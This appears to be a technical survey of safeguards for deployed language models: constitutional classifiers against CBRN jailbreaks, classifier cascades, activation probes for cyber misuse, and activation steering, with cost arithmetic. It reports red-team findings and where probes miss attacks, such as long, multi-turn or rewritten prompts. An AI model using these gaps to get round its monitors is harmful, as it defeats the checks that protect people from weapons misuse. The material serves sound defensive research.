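Anthropic has published the fullest account of a classifier system on a commercial service. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field.

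The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each rule. Other models translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and the team adds harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. Because the training data is generated from the rules, a change in policy starts with an edit to the rules.

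The January 2025 system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read only the response and gave a score at every token, which it learned by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\log p_t$ for a harmful response and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting far from a normal language model. Since every token has the label of the whole response, the classifier learns to predict whether the complete response will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing $p_t$ with the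 highest score so far, which matches live use because a stopped response cannot resume. This worked better, although only the highest-scoring token then contributes to the gradient.

The results come from two versions of the classifier, and the long human test covered only the earlier, stricter prototype. The team invited 405 people to attack this prototype, which was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a strategy that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests. A later version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai.

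With a 23.7 per cent overhead, an operator with 100 GPUs needs about 24 more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor designed to reduce that overhead and fix a weakness in the design. A classifier that sees only the response can miss harm that is obvious when the response is read with the prompt. The new "exchange classifier" reads both, checking the response as the model generates it. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

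### The arithmetic of a cascade

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads every exchange and escalates only suspicious ones. The average cost per exchange is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + p \times c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the first and second classifiers and $p$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In their system $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$, and $p$ was about 10 per cent. The cost is then 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 times $c_2$, and the first classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77 per cent of it.

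By this formula, running the second classifier on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. The reported reduction in compute from the original exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a newer model and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of 3. The cascade itself therefore accounted for a factor of about 1.8.

A cascade like this can catch only what its first classifier escalates, so the team set that classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of past attacks and accepted many false alarms at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens in two steps, but its fast first classifier detects only whether the content concerns biology.

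The first classifier accounts for 77 per cent of the total compute, so even if it escalated nothing, the total would fall by only 23 per cent. Further savings therefore have to come from a first classifier that uses less compute. A probe uses almost none. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier Anthropic work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes perform about as well as a dedicated classifier 2 per cent of the size of the protected model.

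### Training a probe to judge a stream

A linear probe scores each token by itself, so one odd hidden state can trigger a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores during training by averaging $z_t$ over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens have $z = -4$ and one has $z = 6$, the unsmoothed probability of harm at that one token is 0.998. Averaging $z$ over all sixteen tokens gives −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03. In live use, the server keeps an exponential moving average instead, because it needs to store only one number per request.

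The training labels create another difficulty, since they apply to the whole exchange. Take two responses with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The remedy is to weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe already rates it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

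With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, a token with $\bar z = 2$ gets about 400 times the weight of one with $\bar z = -4$. Rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens dominate the loss, so training lowers the high scores that would stop a response by mistake.

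The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed. It beat the small classifier that had been the first stage and nearly matched the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, as did reading fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

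Probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or averaging two text classifiers. The production system therefore combines the two. A probe monitors every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the server calls a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's $z$ plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives average compute of 0.055 times $c_2$, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

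| System | Compute (previous safeguard = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous safeguard (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the previous safeguard's computation, not the model's own. If the previous safeguard added about as much computation as the January 2025 version did, the new one adds a little under 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

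Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for their final system, compared with 0.38 per cent in January 2025. The drop is smaller when measured against the previous safeguard in their table, which refused 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it.

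The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous safeguard, two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, five in 569,000 against the cascade, and one in 198,000 against the production system. That single discovery is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the previous safeguard's rate. The tests also differed in the models protected and in some of the questions and rewards. The evidence that the production system uses much less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the reward programme found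 some for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

The Anthropic comparison cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts about a million, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the prompts. The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, they placed similar requests among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to nearly the model's limit.

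The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose an attack has 200 tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but in a prompt of a million tokens there are many chances for a harmless token to score highly.

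| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

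An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but over a very long prompt the harmful tokens still get lost among the rest. Kramár and colleagues confined the weighting to windows of ten tokens and took the highest-scoring window:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ its learned weight. (The actual probe has ten such sets of weights.) This probe never saw a long prompt in training, yet it did nearly as well on them as the attention probe that had, whose training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The moving-average probe resembles Anthropic's in live use, but its training lacked Anthropic's weighted loss, so its many false alarms do not show that Anthropic's would behave the same way.

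Traffic in use also differed from the training data in ways other than length. The windowed probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of those that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14 per cent and 21 per cent respectively. No classifier was best on every kind of traffic. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

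In their cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars overlap. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, sends every suspicious exchange to the second classifier, including those the probe flags with high confidence.

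### Iris Cyber Probe

When an agent uses tools, one session can contain hours of legitimate work and a single harmful request, so the operator also needs to know where the harm is. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI built Iris Cyber Probe for this purpose and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The probe reads one layer of the company's Beam-501B-A23B model and has about 350,000 weights. Unlike a linear probe, it is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a small internal state and updates it at every token, so a score can depend on what happened much earlier.

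The training data came from over 52,000 sessions, called traces. A language model split each trace into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately, producing about a million labelled chunks. In a matched comparison, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harm than probes trained on one label per trace, but slightly worse at detecting whether a trace contained any harm.

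Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with a text monitor, the language model Kimi K3 given a written policy. They set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation traces. On new traces, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7 per cent. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points for whole traces, with the probe flagging 94.1 per cent of harmful traces and Kimi K3 flagging 92.6 per cent. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8 per cent against 7.2 per cent), mostly within harmful traces. Some of the probe's advantage comes from training, because its training labels came from the same multi-step procedure that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 had no special training and judged each chunk in a single call.

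The text monitor did better on some other tests. The probe caught 78.7 per cent of harmful isolated requests and wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 per cent. The probe's rate is far below 5 per cent because the validation traces were deliberately difficult, but the probe would still interrupt about one ordinary session in 180.

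A probe can detect harm reliably over a whole trace but still flag it too late for the server to intervene. Of 2,828 harmful traces, the probe first flagged 1,865 before or during the first harmful chunk and 795 after it, and it never flagged the other 168. On recorded attacks against Beam, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, counting attacks flagged by the end of the response as blocked. The attackers had not faced the probe, so the test does not show how well it would work against attackers trying to evade it.

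Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe on a live server, which held back each token until its score arrived. Beam ran on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. With the probe on a fifth GPU, total throughput fell by only 0.6 per cent, but throughput per GPU fell by about a fifth because the server used 25 per cent more hardware. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8 per cent, so sharing is better for an operator short of GPUs. In both cases the probe's own computation is negligible, and the slowdown comes from scheduling and waiting for scores.

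## How does activation steering change a model's output?

Activation steering adds a steering vector to a model's hidden states, whereas an activation probe only reads them. The operator first needs a vector that corresponds to the trait they want to steer, such as formality.

### Finding the vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version that needs only two prompts, one for the trait (such as love) and one for its opposite (such as hate). The steering vector is the difference between the model's hidden states for the two prompts at a chosen layer.

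A single pair gives a noisy vector, because two prompts differ in many ways besides the trait. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. In one of their multiple-choice questions, a user asks whether the model would agree to a change that makes it speak in more slang. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same options, and only the answer letter at the end differs. The team recorded the hidden state at that letter and averaged the differences:

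$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\big)$$

Here $x_i^+$ ends with the answer that shows the trait, $x_i^-$ ends with the opposite answer, and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, including the topic. The difference between the letters A and B remains in each pair, but it cancels in the average if the trait's answer is A about as often as B.

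During generation, the server adds the steering vector $v$, scaled by the steering strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ at the same layer: $h' = h + \alpha v$. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the trait. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, which leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged.

### A formality vector in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. An operator writes three messages in a formal and a casual style and records these (invented) states:

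| Message | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Asking for a refund | (6, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Discussing the weather | (2, 5) | (1, 7) | (1, −2) |

The states vary a lot with the topic, but the first number is always higher in the formal version. The steering vector is the average difference, (2, −1).

Suppose the model is about to greet someone, its hidden state is (2, 3), and the server steers after the last layer. The model then scores each possible token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's stored vector, which is (0.6, 0.2) for "Hello", (0.2, 0.6) for "Hey" and (0.8, −1.2) for "Whereas". Without steering, "Hello" scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 and "Hey" scores 2.2, so "Hey" is more likely. Steering with α = 1 changes the state to (4, 2). "Hello" then scores 2.8 and "Hey" scores 2.0, so "Hello"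 is more likely.

| Steering strength α | Hidden state | "Hello" | "Hey" | "Whereas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 4) | 17% | 83% | under 1% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 1 | (4, 2) | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 4 | (10, −1) | 3% | under 1% | 97% |

At α = 4 the vector outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and the model outputs a word that is formal but isn't a greeting. Panickssery and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. Large multipliers made open-ended answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the team kept to a moderate range.

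Deployed models are usually steered at a middle layer, and the later layers do not respond in exact proportion to the steering strength α. The effect of a given α also depends on the length of the vector, since a vector twice as long needs half the strength. α therefore has to be tuned again for each new vector or layer.

### Are concepts really directions?

Steering a model toward formality works only if formality corresponds to roughly the same direction whether the message is about a meeting or a refund. This assumption is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, point out that steering needs only an approximate direction that is stable enough for an intervention to have a predictable effect, so the hypothesis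 does not have to hold for every concept, layer and model.

An operator can check for such a direction before steering by projecting the hidden states from contrasting answers onto two dimensions and looking for separate clusters. When Panickssery and colleagues did this with the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, the clusters for refusing and complying answers appeared suddenly at layer 10.

Clear clusters do not guarantee a useful vector. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example from a dataset about seeking wealth, where the question is whether to keep a buried gold deposit secret or tell the authorities. They appended the answer "(A)", for keeping it secret, and added the wealth-seeking vector, but the model's continuation recommended honesty. The hidden state at the letter "A" encoded a choice that the model did not then express, so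 a vector built from such states may miss the behaviour.

The contrasting examples can also differ in something other than the trait. If all the formal messages are longer, the vector will probably make answers longer too. Adding any large enough vector changes a model's answers, so a change alone is weak evidence that the vector represents the trait. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) controls for this with random vectors of the same magnitude.

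### Choosing the layer and the tokens

At an early layer the model may not have computed the trait yet, and at a late layer little computation remains for the vector to influence. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) tested all 4,960 ways to steer three of 32 layers in two models with about eight billion weights each. The effective layers were in a middle band. Their vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.61, so one layer could often replace another. Choosing the three layers with the largest individual effects worked nearly as well as the full search.

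Methods also differ in where they add the vector. The 2023 method adds it only at the start of the text, Panickssery and colleagues add it to the response, and Cao and colleagues add it to every token, including those in the prompt. The position for recording hidden states is a separate choice. In the Llama 2 experiments, it was the position of a single answer letter, although the server later added the vector throughout a free-form response.

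### Learning the vector or a richer edit

An operator can also learn the steering vector $v$ by gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only $v$ until the steered model assigns high probability to example responses that show the trait. Because it trains on the responses themselves, this method avoids the problem of relying on a hidden state recorded before the response.

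A fixed vector makes the same change to every hidden state, whether or not the text is already formal. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) makes a change that depends on the state. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a version called LoReFT:

$$h' = h + \alpha R\,\big(W^\top h + b - R^\top h\big)$$

The columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. $R^\top h$ is the hidden state's current position along those directions, and $W^\top h + b$ is a learned target position. At α = 1, the edit moves the state to the target along those directions and leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to them. For example, if the only direction represented formality and the target were a fixed, formal level, the edit would move the hidden state of a casual message a long way but barely change that of a formal message.

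With four directions and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, LoReFT has 32,772 trainable numbers per layer, about eight times as many as a single vector. Despite this extra flexibility, it did much worse than a single vector on the two largest models Wu and colleagues tested, though it did well on the smallest. They note that a wider search for settings might have improved LoReFT's results.

### Vectors trained on preferences

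BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), the method that Cao and colleagues propose, applies the idea of DPO to a steering vector. Instead of using a separate reference model, it compares one frozen model with itself, with and without the vector:

$$\rho_v(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x;\, h + v) - \log \pi(y \mid x;\, h)$$

This log-ratio takes the place of DPO's in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(d\,\beta\,\big(\rho_{dv}(y_T) - \rho_{dv}(y_O)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

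where $y_T$ shows the target behaviour, $y_O$ shows its opposite, and $d$ is randomly +1 or −1 for each batch. When $d$ is +1, training makes the added vector favour the target response. When $d$ is −1, it makes the subtracted vector favour the opposite. The result is a dial that works both ways. For example, Cao and colleagues trained a vector for making things up and asked Llama 2 whether NATO is a multinational rock band. With the vector added, the model agreed and praised the band's music, and with it subtracted, the model explained that NATO is a military alliance.

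For Llama 2 7B, BiPO trains 4,096 numbers, compared with about 6.8 million in the rank-8 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B described earlier. Training still requires backpropagation through the later layers, so it uses more memory than recording hidden states. Like DPO, BiPO could in principle make both the preferred and rejected responses less likely.

Wu and colleagues argue that the comparison with the unsteered model holds BiPO back. Steering often asks for responses that the original model finds very unlikely, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), drops the log-ratios and compares average log-probabilities per token under steering:

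$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x;\, h + \alpha v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x;\, h + \alpha v)$$

Here $y_c$ is the response with the concept, $y$ is the ordinary response, and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The weight $\beta^+$ is at least 1 and grows when $y_c$ is much less likely than $y$ under the original model, so the original model still influences training. Each training step uses a randomly chosen steering strength, which made training more stable.

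For the opposite behaviour, RePS does not train with a subtracted vector. It removes the part of the hidden state that points along $v$ and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\, h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

In the formality example, the steered state (4, 2) has a dot product of 6 with the vector (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. Subtracting 6/5, or 1.2, times the vector gives (1.6, 3.2), which has no component in the vector's direction. A state that already points away from formality stays unchanged. RePS vectors scored far higher than BiPO vectors on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, but prompting beat RePS vectors in five of six comparisons.

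### Steering through a sparse autoencoder

A single number in a hidden state usually contributes to many concepts, so a steering vector can affect traits other than its target. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to isolate these concepts. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

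Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, steer by changing the features:

$$h' = \text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h) + \alpha s)\big) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big)$$

Here $s$ is a steering vector with one entry per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last bracketed term adds back the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a strength of zero leaves the hidden state unchanged.

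An autoencoder's decoder is usually linear, in which case increasing features adds the same fixed vector to every hidden state, as ordinary steering does. The mechanism differs only when the operator lowers a feature, because ReLU stops it at zero and an inactive feature does not change. The autoencoder therefore helps mainly in choosing the steering direction. An operator can choose a feature by its label or average the differences between encoded examples.

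YaPO trains $s$ with BiPO's loss. This loss compares each response's probability under the steered model with its probability under the unsteered one, although Bounhar and colleagues call their method reference-free. When they trained the 2B version of Google's Gemma 2 to answer questions about particular cultures, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. They attribute the faster training to cleaner features, but YaPO also has many more numbers to adjust, which could explain some of the speed. In free-form answers, YaPO did better than BiPO in Arabic and worse in Portuguese.

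### Conditional steering

A fixed refusal vector makes a model refuse almost everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added one to Hermes 2 Pro, a model with eight billion weights. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19 to 98 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 1 to 92 per cent. Their method, CAST, adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition:

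$$h' = h + f(h_c)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h_c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h_c,\, \text{proj}_c h_c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, and $h_c$ is the hidden state at the layer where the server checks for that kind of prompt. The projection $\text{proj}_c h_c$ is the part of that state along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. In this form, the similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between $h_c$ and $c$, so a state pointing directly away from $c$ scores as highly as one pointing along it. The working version also applies tanh to the projection.

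Lee and colleagues found $c$ using 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless instructions. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens, centred the results and took the direction in which they varied most. They derived the refusal vector from instructions followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer. They then searched over layers, thresholds and whether to steer above or below the threshold, and chose the rule that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, the rule was to steer if the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

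The server checks the condition once, when it processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the server adds the refusal vector at later layers throughout the response. With this rule, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83 per cent of the harmful prompts and 2.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

CAST combines a steering step with a classifier that works like an activation probe on the prompt. When a probe flags a prompt, the server can block the request, whereas CAST applies a steering vector that makes the model more likely to refuse. CAST can therefore fail on a harmful prompt if the classifier misses it or if the vector does not produce a refusal. Because the server checks only the prompt, CAST also cannot react if the response becomes harmful later.

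Operators can combine conditions, each with its own layer and threshold, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which suits a specialised health assistant. The reversed comparison also worked on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. It worked best when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

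### Adjusting the strength to the text

A threshold treats a borderline prompt as either entirely in or entirely out. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, describe a more general form:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(\hat h)\, v(\hat h)$$

The gate $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to steer. Both the gate and the steering vector can depend on $\hat h$, a summary of the prompt's hidden states. FineSteer groups the differences between good and bad responses into clusters and takes one vector from each. For each prompt, it mixes these vectors in proportions chosen for that prompt and adds a small learned correction.

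DSAS, from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, sets the gate separately for every token and layer. For an additive vector, it comes down to

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(u^\top h + b)$$

This gate has the same form as a linear activation probe. It is trained to distinguish unwanted text, such as insults, from neutral text that steering should leave alone. Training uses the average hidden state of each text, so individual tokens don't need labels. If steering at an early layer has already moved a token away from the unwanted region, the gate's value at the next layer is lower.

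*Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) uses a small network to read the last prompt token and set one steering strength for the whole response, plus a weight for each layer. The network is trained to output a strength of 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The loss does not include the layer weights, so training affects them only through the part of the network used to compute both the weights and the strength.

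Nelwan and Wicaksono's results suggest that adjusting the choice of layers in detail for each prompt may add little. In a test with yes-or-no questions, they trained a system to rank the layers for each prompt. A simpler system predicted which answer fitted the trait and then used one of two fixed sets of layers. It matched or beat the ranking system in 19 of 24 comparisons.

Prompting itself does not act evenly on every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's hidden states on the same response with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed some tokens' states a lot and others' hardly at all. They trained a replacement that predicts each token's strength from its hidden state:

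$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\, w^\top h + b)\,v$$

Training brings the steered hidden states close to those that a prompt produces, or makes the prompted response more likely. The prompt must already work at least some of the time. Judge models can filter out its failures before training, so the trained steering can end up more reliable than the prompt.

### Data and training

| Method | Data | Training |
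|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (Panickssery and colleagues) | Hundreds of contrasting pairs | No gradients; under five minutes on one GPU |
| BiPO (Cao and colleagues) | 307 to 700 examples per behaviour, with target and opposite responses | 1 to 20 passes over the data on one A100 GPU |
| RePS (Wu and colleagues) | 72 pairs per concept, with steered responses from GPT-4o mini | Gradient training with random strengths |
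| YaPO (Bounhar and colleagues) | Preference pairs | Gradient training, plus an existing autoencoder for the chosen layer |
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | 10,000 pairs for refusal; 8,100 prompts for the harmful condition | No gradients; most experiments take under an hour, mainly for the search |
| DSAS (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Unwanted, wanted and neutral texts | One small classifier per layer, plus the steering method it adjusts |

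These figures mostly exclude the search for good settings. Wu and colleagues did 72 training runs for each combination of method and loss on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones, to choose layers, learning rates and other settings. Lee and colleagues automated the search for the condition but chose the refusal vector's layers and strength by hand.

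## How much latency and memory does each method add?

The memory each method needs follows from the model's dimensions. In 16-bit precision, every number takes two bytes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8B model 32 layers, each with eight key/value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, so one token in the KV cache takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

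(A KiB is 1,024 bytes.) The number of cached tokens that a control displaces is a convenient measure of its size.

A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KiB, a sixteenth of the memory that one token takes in the key-value cache. A separate vector for each of the 32 layers takes 256 KiB, as much as two tokens. Storing a different single-layer vector for each of 1,000 customers takes only as much memory as about 62 tokens.

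A LoRA adapter is much larger. At rank 16, the correction to a matrix has 16 × (inputs + outputs) numbers. Each layer has two attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, two of 4,096 × 1,024, and three feed-forward matrices between widths of 4,096 and 14,336. An adapter on all of them has

$$32 \times 16 \times (2 \times 8{,}192 + 2 \times 5{,}120 + 3 \times 18{,}432) \approx 41.9 \text{ million}$$

numbers. That is 80 MiB, or 640 tokens of cache. DPO weights merged into the model add nothing, as long as the new model replaces the old one.

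A guard model with one billion weights takes 2 GB of memory, as much as the protected model's KV cache uses for about 15,000 tokens. One with eight billion takes about 16 GB, equal to the cache for 122,000 tokens. For comparison, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of a single 128,000-token conversation on Llama-3-8B at 16.8 GB. A guard model also needs its own KV cache for the text it reads. If it has the same architecture as the protected model and follows a response as it streams, it needs another 128 KiB for every token.

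How much each method reduces the number of users a GPU can serve at once depends on the GPU. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal for giving assistants long-term memory, estimates that an H200 with 141 GB can hold Llama-3.1-8B and about 385 requests of roughly 2,200 tokens each, plus a shared 500-token prompt. By the same formula, adding a rank-16 adapter leaves the number at 385, a 1B guard model lowers it to 378, and an 8B guard model lowers it to 329. On the 24 GB card described earlier, an 8B guard model does not fit beside the protected model, and a 1B guard model takes the space of nearly four of the 15 long requests.

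The shared prompt takes 65.5 MB because the server stores it once. Separate copies for 385 requests would take 25 GB, more than the 8B guard model uses. A prompt's memory use therefore depends less on its length than on how many users share it.

### Arithmetic per token

Multiplying a hidden state by a matrix takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The matrices of Llama-3.1-8B contain about 7.5 billion weights. Most of its other weights are in the table of input vectors, which the model only looks up. Each token therefore needs about 15 billion operations for the matrices. Attention adds 524,288 operations for each earlier token, because each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers does 128 multiplications and 128 additions with the key and as many with the value.

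| Control | Memory | Equivalent in cached tokens | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 8 KiB | 1/16 | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Linear activation probe, all layers | 256 KiB | 2 | 262,000 | 0.002% |
| Steering prompt of 100 tokens | 12.5 MiB | 100 | 52 million | 0.35% |
| Rank-16 LoRA adapter, kept separate | 80 MiB | 640 | 84 million | 0.56% |
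| Merged DPO weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Guard model, 1B | 2 GB | 15,000 | 2 billion | 13% |
| Guard model, 8B | 16 GB | 122,000 | 15 billion | 100% |

The steering figure is for a server that has already multiplied the vector by α. The guard models' figures are operations per token the guard processes, including its instructions. The prompt's figure excludes the initial processing of its 100 tokens, which the server does only once for all users with prefix caching.

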